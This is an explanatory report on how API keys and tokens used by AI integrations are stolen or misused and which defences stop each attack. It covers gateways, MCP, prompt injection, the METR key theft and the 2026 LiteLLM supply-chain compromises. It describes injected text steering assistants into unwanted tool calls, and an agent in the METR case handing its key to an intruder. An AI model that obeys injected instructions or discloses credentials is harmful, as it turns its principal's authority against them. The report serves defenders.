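# How API keys and tokens used by AI integrations are stolen or misused, and which defences stop each attack

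## How AI integrations use keys and tokens

An AI integration is software that connects a language model to other systems, such as a code editor, a mailbox or a customer database. The model usually runs on the servers of the model provider, the company that sells access to it, while other companies often hold the data. Each connection needs a credential, which is a secret string that the software sends with a request so that the server can decide whether to answer. Credentials and most ways of stealing them are much older than language models. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 earlier works, concludes that systems built on language models face the threats of ordinary software as well as some specific to language models.

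A coding assistant illustrates most of how AI integrations use keys and tokens. A developer types a request, and the assistant sends it to a model with some of the code. The model replies with text or with a tool call, a structured request for the assistant to run a command or fetch data. The assistant carries out the call, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the job is done. The developer's machine therefore sends requests both to the model provider and to services such as the code host, the company that stores the source code. The example below is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, because Anthropic documents in detail where the assistant keeps each credential.

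### From the assistant to the model provider

The simplest credential on this path is a provider key, an API key that the model provider issues. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) The key authorises model calls, which the provider bills to the key's owner. Claude Code can read the key from an environment variable and then send it in a header of every request, as Anthropic's *Authentication* describes. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts, and any other program the developer starts from the same terminal session normally receives a copy too.

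In Claude Code, an API key set as an environment variable takes priority over the developer's own subscription. Anthropic's *Manage API key environment variables in Claude Code* warns that this can cause unexpected charges, because usage is billed to the account that owns the key, whoever is logged in. Criminals exploit the same billing rule when they run models on stolen credentials at the owner's expense, a practice called LLMjacking.

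Instead of using a key, the developer can log in through a browser. The login uses OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on an account without learning its password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out the steps. The application asks the account's owner for permission, which is called the OAuth grant once the owner agrees. The application exchanges the grant for an access token at an authorization server and sends the token with each later request. In the paper's sample reply, the access token lasts 3,600 seconds and comes with a refresh token, which the application uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. The paper recommends that access tokens last an hour or less, so that a leaked one soon stops working. A refresh token lasts longer, and a thief who copies one can often keep getting access tokens until somebody revokes the grant.

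For developers who pay by usage, Anthropic now labels the OAuth login "recommended" and the creation of an API key "legacy". The key is static, while Claude Code renews the login automatically. Claude Code can also generate an OAuth token that lasts a year, for automated jobs that have no access to a browser. Anthropic limits that token's scope, the set of actions and data that a credential permits, to model requests. Someone who stole the token could run models for up to a year but could not reach the other services linked to the owner's account.

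Claude Code stores its login in a different place on each operating system. On macOS it uses the Keychain, the system's encrypted store. On Linux it writes a file that only the developer's user account may read, and on Windows it writes a file with similar protection in the user's profile folder. This keeps out other people with accounts on the machine, but not a malicious program that the developer runs by accident, because that program runs under the developer's account. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that a check of version 2.1.257 on Linux found unencrypted access tokens for connected services in the file. SecretSpec has an interest in the matter because it makes a tool for storing secrets, but the finding is consistent with Anthropic's own documentation. Codex, OpenAI's equivalent assistant, lets the user choose between a file and the system's credential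 store, and OpenAI's *Authentication* advises treating the file like a password.

Silverfort, a security company, reported that on macOS a program already running as the user can take Claude Code's credential from the Keychain without triggering a prompt, although Anthropic's desktop application does prompt for the same kind of secret. According to Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS*, Anthropic closed the report as informative within 19 minutes, and Silverfort called the issue a design flaw, not a vulnerability. A prompt would stop a malicious install script that runs once and takes what it can. It would help less against malware that stays on the machine, which could wait for the user to approve a prompt.

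### Why a copy works as well as the original

API keys and ordinary OAuth tokens are bearer credentials: they work for anyone who holds a copy. Suppose that a developer's assistant sends this request to a company's customer database:

```
GET /customers/1042
Authorization: Bearer EXAMPLE-7F3K
```

The server looks up the token, which is the string after "Bearer". It finds that the token exists, has not expired and permits reading customer records, so it returns the record. Ten minutes later, someone who found the token in a log file sends the same request from a rented machine in another country. The lookup gives the same results, so the server returns the record again.

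Neither request proves who sent it. The server's operator may notice an unfamiliar network address and raise an alarm, but a developer working from a train has an unfamiliar address too. Encryption in transit doesn't stop the thief, who can open their own encrypted connection. Two-factor login doesn't help either, because the developer passed that check before the service issued the token. Sender-constrained tokens are designed to prevent this misuse. They work only if the sender proves that they hold the rightful user's private key.

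### Gateways, third-party routers and virtual keys

A company with two hundred developers has good reason to keep its provider key off their laptops. It can do this by running a gateway, which is software that forwards model requests to one or more providers and holds their keys. Each developer has a personal credential for the gateway, while the provider's credential stays on the gateway and serves everybody's traffic, as Anthropic explains in its overview of gateways. When a developer leaves, the company revokes one credential. Anthropic's *LLM gateway* adds that the company can log every model request in one place.

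LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, gives its users virtual keys to use in place of provider keys. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes how the gateway handles a call. The gateway checks that the virtual key is valid and under its budget, then applies rate limits for the key, the user, the team and the whole server. It then picks a provider, translates the request into that provider's format and sends it on. It records the cost after returning the reply.

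An administrator can restrict each virtual key to certain models, give it a budget and an expiry date, and block it at any time. A thief who steals a key with a budget of $50 can run up $50 of charges. But according to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, a key that belongs to an administrator carries the administrator's role and, unless someone restricts it, can manage other keys, users and teams. The master key creates the virtual keys, and LiteLLM's *Production rollout* tells operators to keep it in a secret manager and never to give it to applications.

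The gateway also encrypts the provider credentials it stores, which protects them if someone copies only the database. Encryption cannot protect them from an attacker who controls the running gateway, because the gateway has to decrypt each credential to use it.

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind "https" addresses, protects data only between two machines. The assistant's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which decrypts the request, replaces the virtual key with the provider key, and opens another encrypted connection to the provider. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the gateway therefore holds the whole exchange in plain text, including the prompt, the model's reply, the input and output of every tool, and any password in a file the assistant read. The assistant also cannot tell whether the reply it receives is the one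 the provider sent. Jones and Hardt described a narrower form of the problem in 2012, warning that tokens could be left unprotected behind a server that ended the TLS connection before the request reached its destination. Logging can expose the exchange to more readers, since operators may have gateways send logs to outside monitoring services such as Datadog, one of several that LiteLLM supports.

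When a company runs its own gateway, this plain text stays with its own employees. A third-party router forwards requests in the same way, but an outside operator runs it. Many operators give customers a key for the router and pay the provider from their own accounts, so a customer may never expose a provider key. The operator can still read and change the prompts, replies and tool calls, and researchers have documented some operators abusing this access.

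### From the assistant to the code host

Assistants increasingly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, to reach systems other than the model. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an assistant through this protocol. It may run on the developer's machine or at a remote address. GitHub, the code host, runs an MCP server that lets an assistant review proposed code changes or open an issue, which is an entry in a project's public or private list of problems. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that a typical deployment involves much more than a user and an application, and that trust may have to extend across several systems and organisations.

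When the developer asks for a summary of the open changes in a private project, the model replies with a tool call. The assistant sends the call to GitHub's MCP server with a GitHub credential, and the server returns the changes. The assistant then passes them to the model provider. If they go through a gateway, its operator can read the private code without holding a GitHub credential. The assistant does not need to send the credential to the model, but an assistant with permission to read files could open the file that contains it.

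That credential is either an OAuth token or a personal access token. GitHub's remote server uses OAuth by default and can then reach only what the developer approves at sign-in, subject to the employer's policies. A personal access token is a string that the developer generates in the account settings, with scopes the developer chooses there. GitHub (2025) called OAuth more secure because its credentials are short-lived and renewed automatically.

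Claude Code stores OAuth tokens in the Keychain or the credentials file, while a personal access token usually goes into the MCP server's configuration entry, which by default is in a file in the developer's home directory. Teams can also share a configuration file inside the project, which Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* tells them to check into version control. Anyone who types a token into the shared file shares it with everyone who has access to the project. The file can name an environment variable instead, so that the secret stays on each machine.

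The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification makes authorization optional for MCP servers and has those on the developer's machine take credentials from their environment. Remote servers may keep tokens in a cache or logs, where an attacker may find them, a risk covered in the specification's section on token theft. The specification also requires every server to check that a token was meant for it and forbids servers from passing tokens on to other services. Otherwise, a token for one server might give access to another.

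Scopes limit what an attacker can do with any of these credentials. For example, a developer can limit the permissions Claude Code requests from the messaging service Slack to reading channels, posting messages and searching, even where Slack offers more. The limit works only if the service enforces it. GitHub (2026) describes how its MCP server hides the tools that an older "classic" token does not cover, but shows all tools to the holder of a newer "fine-grained" token and relies on GitHub's API to refuse what the token does not permit. Hiding tools reduces clutter, but only the API's refusal stops a thief, who can skip the MCP server and send requests to the API directly.

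### Theft and misuse

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and does not reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that an AI system treats as an instruction. For example, a stranger might leave such text in a comment on a public project. When a developer asks an assistant for a summary of recent comments, the assistant reads the injected text and may then make tool calls the developer never wanted. Anthropic warns that MCP servers that fetch outside content carry this risk. Moia and colleagues observe that the literature often uses "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably. The distinction matters here because the user is usually the victim of prompt injection, whereas a jailbreak is a user's own attempt to get a model past its restrictions.

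In this example, the assistant still holds the developer's GitHub credential but uses it for the attacker's purposes. This is misuse. In theft, the attacker obtains a copy of the credential and no longer needs the holder. Misuse can do as much damage as theft, particularly with coding assistants, whose tool calls run on the developer's machine with the developer's own authority, as Xie and colleagues stress.

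Most defences against theft do not prevent misuse. Encrypted storage, tokens that expire within the hour and sender-constrained tokens all make a stolen copy harder to get or less useful. So does workload identity federation, in which a machine exchanges an identity it already has for a short-lived token, so that nobody stores a permanent key. But when a credential is misused, the request comes from the machine that is supposed to hold it and carries valid proof. To prevent misuse from causing harm, the developer has to limit what the assistant can do by granting it narrower scopes, requiring a person's approval for consequential actions, or keeping private data out of sessions that read untrusted text. Narrow scopes also limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential, which is a reason to start with them.

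Misuse can also lead to theft if injected text gets the assistant to open the credentials file and send its contents elsewhere. A credential broker prevents this theft. It is a separate service that attaches the credential to approved requests, so the assistant never sees the credential. The assistant could still make a harmful request that the broker's rules allow.

To work out which defence matters in a given incident, a defender needs the answers to four questions:

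- What did the attacker need beforehand? It might be a program running on a laptop, an account at the same router, or merely the ability to post a public comment.
- What trust failed? Somebody relied on a software update, a supplier or a piece of text that did not deserve it.
- What could the credential reach? The answer lies in its scope, its budget and its remaining lifetime, and often goes beyond what the owner used it for.
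- What stopped the attack, or would have? A measure counts only if it acts on a step that the attacker actually took, and in time. Replacing a provider key every month is sensible, but it does not help the owner of a key that a thief empties over a weekend.

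## An exposed key and the market for it: the METR theft of March 2026

In March 2026 an attacker stole a provider key from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and used it to run models for three weeks. METR (2026) published an account of the theft on 31 August and valued the stolen usage at about $600,000. Nobody had published the key, whereas most advice about leaked keys concerns those that developers accidentally publish in source code. Several of the usual defences would not have protected METR's key.

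### How the attacker got the key

METR sorts its data and credentials by sensitivity. Keys to publicly available models rank fairly low, while keys to unreleased models, or to models without their usual safeguards, have stricter protections. METR tries not to slow down researchers who work only with the less sensitive material. The researcher in this case was one of them and had no access to more sensitive material.

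The researcher was running agents, which are models that carry out a task through repeated tool calls, on a personal machine rented from Amazon's cloud. The researcher controlled the agents through a web dashboard and had deliberately made it reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The machine also held a key to METR's account for public models.

The dashboard was "vibe-coded", which usually means an AI model wrote the program from plain-language requests and nobody read the result closely. Its login check failed open, meaning that when the check broke, it let everyone in instead of locking everyone out. For example, a program might ask for a login only if it finds its login settings, so a missing settings file would remove the login without causing an error. The owner may not notice, because a browser that remembers an earlier login would show the same page either way. METR's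 dashboard was open to the internet for several days.

METR suspects that the attacker found the dashboard by going through lists of new websites. One such list comes from the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections. The issuer of a certificate normally enters the site's name in a public log, so that owners can spot certificates that somebody else obtained in their name. Anyone can search the log for new sites whose names mention agents or language models, so keeping a dashboard's address private doesn't hide it.

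The attacker then asked an agent for its key, and the agent revealed it. The attacker was giving orders through the dashboard, as the researcher did, and with the login gone, nothing distinguished the two. The attack was therefore not prompt injection. Encrypting the stored key would not have helped, since the agent could evidently read it in usable form.

The attacker also added their own key for SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote machine. This let them come back even if the researcher repaired the dashboard.

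### Three weeks without an alarm

The stolen usage averaged almost $29,000 a day. METR's staff missed it partly because their evaluations use very large numbers of tokens (the fragments of text by which providers measure and bill model use, not access tokens). They were also used to errors saying that an account had exceeded its permitted rate of requests, since tests of unreleased models often produce them and many are spurious. Not everyone could see data on these refused requests in METR's internal usage dashboard.

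METR got no warning from billing either, because the model developer had granted it the credits for free. No invoice would arrive and no budget would run out. At the time, METR had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

Once the staff realised that no evaluation explained the increase, they traced it to the researcher's machine. METR revoked all of the researcher's access, shut the machine down, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop, keeping copies of both disks for the investigation. It also told the AI company concerned. METR's security consultant, Calif, made its own assessment and confirmed METR's finding that the attacker had compromised only the one key.

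METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines, and researchers now go through a security review before putting an application on the public internet. It added spending alerts to keys that support them and worked to eliminate meaningless alerts. It has also shortened the life of its credentials and now monitors its keys for unusual use.

Attackers targeted METR again in early May. After a tip-off, METR staff watched them probe its public services, relying heavily on AI agents to look for weaknesses, and try to phish employees. METR believes these attackers wanted money and may have been after access to frontier models. A flaw in METR's public viewer for test transcripts would have let them read unpublished data, but METR found no sign that they discovered it. An independent researcher reported the flaw and received a bounty.

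### Why thieves want provider keys

A thief can spend as much as the account allows, because the owner pays. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that many providers set no limit on the tokens an account can consume, because a limit might interrupt a customer's work. These providers bill for usage later, so the owner may learn of the theft only after the thief has run up a very large bill.

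The security company Sysdig traces the first documented cases of LLMjacking to mid-2024 and says the name is modelled on cryptojacking, the secret mining of cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Later that year, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* put the potential cost to a victim at over $100,000 a day. Some attackers were selling access to people whom providers had banned or to buyers in sanctioned countries.

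Companies have since received bills of that size. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, draws on incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled for clients. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut the attackers off. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, adds that one attack involved more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. Cryptojacking costs its victims money much more slowly. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking from now on.

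The Hacker News reports that these attackers most commonly got in with an exposed or stolen cloud credential, such as the key of a service account (an identity that a program uses), rather than with a provider key. Cloud companies sell access to models alongside storage and computing, so a cloud credential with broad permissions can run models too. Sugue notes that in several incidents the victim had never switched on the cloud's models, and the attackers did it themselves. A company that uses no AI can therefore receive a large bill for it, which is one reason Google advises treating any unauthorised activation of model services as a critical security incident.

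A broad cloud credential can also give an attacker access to others. The Hacker News describes intruders who searched private code, logs and databases for further secrets and copied outside companies' API keys from the victim's secret manager. Sugue reports that one attacker kept creating and deleting service accounts while watching the victim's billing page to see how much damage they had done. Revoking only the account in yesterday's log won't stop an attacker like this, who will already have moved to a new one.

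The resale trade explains the scale. Sugue reports that one service left a victim with almost $1 million in model costs while selling its customers unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month. A reseller that paid for the models would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at that price to cover $1 million, but this service did not pay for them, so it could make money from its first customer.

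Muncaster reports that Google has also begun to see criminals specialise. Some break in, and others run gateways that pool stolen access and resell it, which Google calls "LLM Mixers". If an owner revokes a stolen key, a mixer with many keys can presumably switch to another with little disruption to its customers. Attackers may also exploit flaws in companies' own gateway software.

Some of the demand comes from people who don't think of themselves as criminals. Unit 42 describes a large grey market of short-lived vendors, commonly called transfer stations, that sell access to AI models at a fraction of the retail price. Customers use them to avoid high prices or providers' regional restrictions.

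Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoy servers set up to look like exposed AI systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day, between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar Security, which discovered the campaign, attributed it to three connected groups that found exposed systems, checked that they worked and sold access to them. The attackers looked for open MCP servers as well as models.

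*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a finding by the security company Bitsight that stolen keys power an autonomous hacking tool sold in criminal forums. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Sugue's publication that attackers steal model access partly to gain an advantage of scale over defenders. The owner of a stolen key may therefore be paying for attacks on other people, and the provider's records will show those attacks under the owner's account.

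### How quickly bots find a published key

Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University used decoy keys to measure how quickly someone finds a published credential. *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (Markovic, 2026) describes their experiment. The researchers hid the keys in container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Developers publish images in online collections called registries, and the best known, Docker Hub, holds over 14 million.

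Over four months, the researchers published 300 copies of nginx, a common web server, in eight registries. Each copy contained decoy keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud), OpenAI and Anthropic. Although the researchers did not advertise the copies, AWS received over 140,000 requests made with the decoy keys from more than 5,000 network addresses, and thieves emptied the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts.

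The first 100 images were all published on Docker Hub. The fastest thief tried an AWS key 7.86 seconds after publication, and the median delay was 51 seconds. Thieves had used 93% of the AWS keys within five minutes and all of them within fifteen. Docker Hub's download counter lags by five or six minutes, so an owner watching it closely would still have been too late.

The bots worked this fast because they did not run the software. The researchers had built in hidden alarms that would go off if anyone started the software, and none went off in the first round. An image consists of layers, and its public description records how the developer built each one. A bot can use that description to guess which layers contain credentials, then download and search only those. In the second round of 200 images, those with names that hinted at sensitive systems averaged more than twice as many downloads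 on Docker Hub as those with bland names.

The times in seconds apply only to AWS keys. Thieves made a few calls with the OpenAI keys after each upload, apparently to check that the keys worked, and then left them alone for several weeks. About a month after the last upload, a single key received 143 requests in under 24 hours. These used over 18 million input tokens, about 126,000 per request (roughly the length of a novel), and emptied the account. The Anthropic keys lasted until the researchers updated the image on day 8, and thieves then drained them in a single day.

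Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis suspect that somebody held the tested keys in stock until a buyer used them. They call this speculation, but it agrees with Google's observation that breaking in and reselling have become separate trades. If they are right, a quiet account doesn't prove that a key is safe. When an owner finds a leaked key with a few small calls and then no activity for two weeks, someone may still be holding it for a buyer.

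Some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the second round had restricted permissions, and thieves did not use any of these to consume tokens. The researchers conclude that the bots can recognise restricted keys and skip them. Restricting permissions therefore seems to protect keys with a narrow purpose, such as reading usage figures. It would not have helped METR's researcher, whose agents needed a key that could run models.

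Thieves also search ordinary websites for keys. In late August and early September 2026, decoy web servers gave fake AWS credentials to anyone who requested the kinds of files where developers keep secrets. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), by the security researcher hrbrmstr, reports that one operator took 53 of these credentials over six days and tried to use them on Amazon's model service within ten seconds of each theft. The operator chose the cheapest model available, which suggests they wanted to test the credentials more than use the model. They also disguised their requests as coming from many different visitors, including the crawlers of well-known AI companies, so filtering visitors by the name they give would not have stopped them.

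### Scanning, revocation and rotation

The surest defence is never to put the key in a file that other people will receive. The program can instead read it from an environment variable or fetch it from a secret manager when it starts. Although developers have known this for years, secrets still leak. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* cites the security company GitGuardian's count of 23.8 million secrets in changes that developers published on GitHub in 2024.

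*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) also reports that nearly one in twenty of the public projects GitGuardian scanned contained at least one secret. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025 and an 81% rise in secrets for AI services. The survey also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP servers, of which 2,117 were valid.

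Secret scanners, which are programs that search files for strings that look like credentials, catch some of these mistakes. If a scanner catches a key before publication, either on the developer's machine or at a code host that then refuses the upload, thieves never see it. If the scanner runs only after publication, the Stony Brook times suggest that bots will usually find the key first.

Scanners also raise many false alarms. *TruffleHog*, a widely used scanner, flagged at least one secret in 76.9% of the images that *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) examined, with 4.9 million findings in all. Most were example keys, test data or material that was already public. *Dr. Docker*, an earlier study that the paper cites, filtered out 99.3% of its raw detections. People who have to read a thousand alerts to find about seven real candidates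 will soon stop reading them, much as METR's staff had learned to ignore rate-limit errors. A scanner can reduce the noise by checking with the issuer whether each key still works, as the thieves do.

Automatic revocation cancels a leaked key without waiting for a person to act. GitHub, for example, searches public projects for keys in the formats of participating companies and reports any match to the company that issued the key, which can then cancel it. Even this may be too slow for an AWS key that a bot tries within a minute. In the Stony Brook study, days or weeks passed between the first test of the provider keys and their heavy use, so cancelling them within an hour would have made any copies worthless before they cost much. One of the OpenAI decoys still worked about a month after the last upload, so apparently no automatic check had caught it in its container image.

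A developer who discovers a leaked key has to rotate it, which means creating a new key and revoking the old one. Deleting the key from the file is not enough, because the issuer still accepts it and bots may already have a copy. The deleted text also usually survives in the project's version history or in an earlier layer of the image. Flare's *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* shows how often developers delete a key without revoking it. In one month of scanning, the security company found secrets in more than 10,000 images, and keys for AI models were the most common kind, with almost 4,000. Developers had often removed the secret from the image, but 75% had not revoked or replaced it.

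### What would have protected METR

Secret scanning and automatic revocation of published keys would not have stopped the theft, because METR's key never appeared in a public file. It was on a running machine, and the attacker got it by asking an agent. A provider could also cancel a key because its usage looks abnormal, but METR's legitimate usage was so large and irregular that its own staff could not distinguish the attacker's usage from it for three weeks.

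Rotating the key regularly, even every week, would have achieved little by itself, because the attacker had SSH access and could have read each new key once it reached the machine. METR had to shut the machine down as well as replace its credentials.

Keeping the key off a personal machine would have prevented this theft, and METR's stricter policy addresses that. Company machines are safer because of the network isolation, central login and monitoring around them. The agent would still have revealed the key if METR had put the same dashboard on one of its own servers and opened it to the internet. Flare found a similar gap on Docker Hub, where many of the leaks came from accounts that belonged to employees or contractors and that their companies did not monitor.

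A much easier precaution would have been to open the dashboard in a browser that had never logged in. If the login had already failed, the tester would have seen the agents immediately. A login can also fail later, after a change to the program or its settings, so it is worth repeating the test automatically. METR's new security review lets someone other than an application's author ask for these tests before the application goes online.

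A credential broker would have kept the key out of the agents' reach, but an intruder could still have used the open dashboard to tell the agents to run models at METR's expense. If the key had allowed a spending cap, that would have limited the loss in either case.

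## Compromised gateway software: LiteLLM in 2026

METR lost one key from one rented machine, but an attacker who gets into a company's gateway can take all its provider keys at once. In 2026, attackers targeted the LiteLLM gateway in two ways. They put malicious code into its releases, in March and again in October, for companies to install. They also looked for gateways already in use and tried to extract their keys. Delaying upgrades protects a company from a malicious release but leaves it exposed to known flaws for longer, so an operator has to plan for each threat separately.

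### From a security scanner to LiteLLM's publishing token

The Python Package Index (PyPI) is a public collection of packages where Python programmers get much of their shared code. Everyone who installs LiteLLM from PyPI trusts whoever holds LiteLLM's publishing credential. In March 2026 that credential was a permanent token on the company's build system, the machines that automatically test code changes and publish releases.

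JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* traces the theft to another project, Trivy, a program that scans software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of every build, using a script that automatically downloaded the newest version. When attackers published a malicious version, 0.69.4, the script downloaded and ran it. The scanner sent the attackers the credentials it found on the build machine, including GitHub and PyPI tokens, which they used to publish their own versions of LiteLLM.

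*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), gives three reasons why this worked. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read credentials that only the publishing step needed. Those credentials were permanent and stored in environment variables. LiteLLM also had not pinned Trivy, meaning its script did not name the exact version to install.

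The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, were attacking several software collections at once. Trend Micro, a security company, concludes that they reached LiteLLM through the tools its developers used and were not specifically targeting AI systems. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that such a campaign keeps going because the malware steals publishing tokens from developers who install it, and the attackers use those tokens to poison more packages.

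The attackers uploaded the LiteLLM packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the company's normal release process. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a customer who read it before upgrading would have found nothing wrong. The one visible sign was that GitHub had no release matching the new version on PyPI, as FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) points out.

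### What the malware took, and how it came to light

The attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains how they differed. In 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway's main server file and ran when a program loaded the gateway, so a program that used only LiteLLM's other functions might not have run it. Version 1.82.8 added a configuration file that Python reads every time it starts, so any Python program on the machine would run the malware, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. PyPI describes the malware as running on installation, which is close to true in practice for 1.82.8, because the next Python program to start would run it.

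The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, command history and cryptocurrency wallets. On a machine that runs a gateway, the environment variables often include the provider keys and the gateway's own master key. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that contained LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the company.

The malware also tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system for running containers across a group of machines. If it found a Kubernetes token, it read all the group's secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every machine. A company in that position could not recover just by replacing the keys on the machine where it had installed LiteLLM.

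FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, found the malware because of a bug in its code. One of the company's engineers was using the code editor Cursor with an MCP plugin that had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The malware's start-up file launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on until the machine crashed. The engineer used Claude Code to trace the cause, and FutureSearch reported the release to PyPI and LiteLLM. Without this bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

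News was hard to find on LiteLLM's GitHub page that day. FutureSearch reports that hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion and that the project owner's account closed it as "not planned". FutureSearch concluded that attackers had very likely taken over the account. When maintainers may have lost control of their accounts, the package index and independent researchers are safer sources of information.

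### How long the releases were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the two versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, meaning it stopped offering them for download. PyPI puts the exposure at 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first report arriving 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and the quarantine following 1 hour and 12 minutes later.

PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine. If it is right, nobody had reported the packages within the 40 minutes that LiteLLM estimated. LiteLLM's advice is more cautious than its estimate, and warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC may be affected.

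PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 47,000, but over only 46 minutes. Neither figure measures the number of victims, since an automated build may download the same package many times a day.

PyPI's count does show how often people install the newest version. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would be roughly 258,000 times while the malicious versions were available. The 119,000 downloads are 46% of that. FutureSearch also found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions.

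### The October release

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process, replaced its credentials, began pinning its build tools and hired Google's Mandiant to investigate. Dholakia and Jaffer reported in *April Townhall Updates* that the new process ran its stages in isolated environments. Yet on 21 October 2026 the rebuilt process published another malicious release, version 1.107.0.

The cause was a key that LiteLLM had leaked. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), someone at the company put a configuration file into a public GitHub project on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform on which LiteLLM ran coding agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

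The platform's agents needed to propose code changes on GitHub, so LiteLLM had given the platform a GitHub token. Proposing changes requires few permissions, but this token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's rights. It also came from a login that had already passed the two-factor check, and Wang notes that GitHub does not ask the holder of such a token to confirm sensitive actions again.

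The attacker used the owner's token to add code to internal projects, and this code extracted secrets from the build system. This gave the attacker two engineers' GitHub tokens and access to several other internal systems, where the attacker mainly looked for provider keys.

The attacker then tried to change LiteLLM's release project so that it would fetch the package from a malicious source. The change needed an approval that the attacker could not get, so they used the owner's token to switch off that requirement. Publishing a release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to release bug fixes faster, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. Wang adds that the attacker could have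 removed the device rule with the owner's token anyway, though doing so would have left more conspicuous log entries.

LiteLLM's own system therefore built, signed and published the malicious version. The signature was genuine, so a customer who checked it would have found nothing wrong. A signature shows which system released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the code is safe.

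The release went out at 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI packages were frozen by 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to that registry. In March, users of LiteLLM's official container image had been unaffected because the image installed pinned versions of its dependencies. In October, the attacker also published malicious images, so anyone who had switched to the image for safety was exposed if they pulled the new version.

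In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found two malicious files that ran whenever Python started, one to steal credentials and one to let the attacker back in. In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use. If a company waited until the next morning to replace its credentials, the attacker had most of a day to use them.

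### Which defences stop a malicious release

A lock file pins the exact version of every package a program needs and lists a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The installer rejects anything that does not match the lock file. Both attacks on LiteLLM used new version numbers, so pinning the version alone would have blocked them. The hash helps when an attacker replaces the file behind a version that people already trust. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not produce a proper lock file because it records versions without hashes.

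Pinning would also have stopped the March attack at its first step, because LiteLLM's build system would have kept using an older version of Trivy. But a lock file protects only the project it belongs to. FutureSearch's engineer received the malware through an editor plugin, which a lock file in the company's own code would not have covered.

PyPI suggests a **waiting period**, in which the installer ignores any package less than, for example, three days old. A developer can set this once for the whole machine, and it also covers packages installed as dependencies of other packages. PyPI stopped offering both malicious releases in under three hours, so even a one-day wait would have been enough. The method relies on someone else installing the package first and noticing a problem. In March the malware was noticed because it crashed a machine, but malware with less obvious effects might go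 undetected for more than three days.

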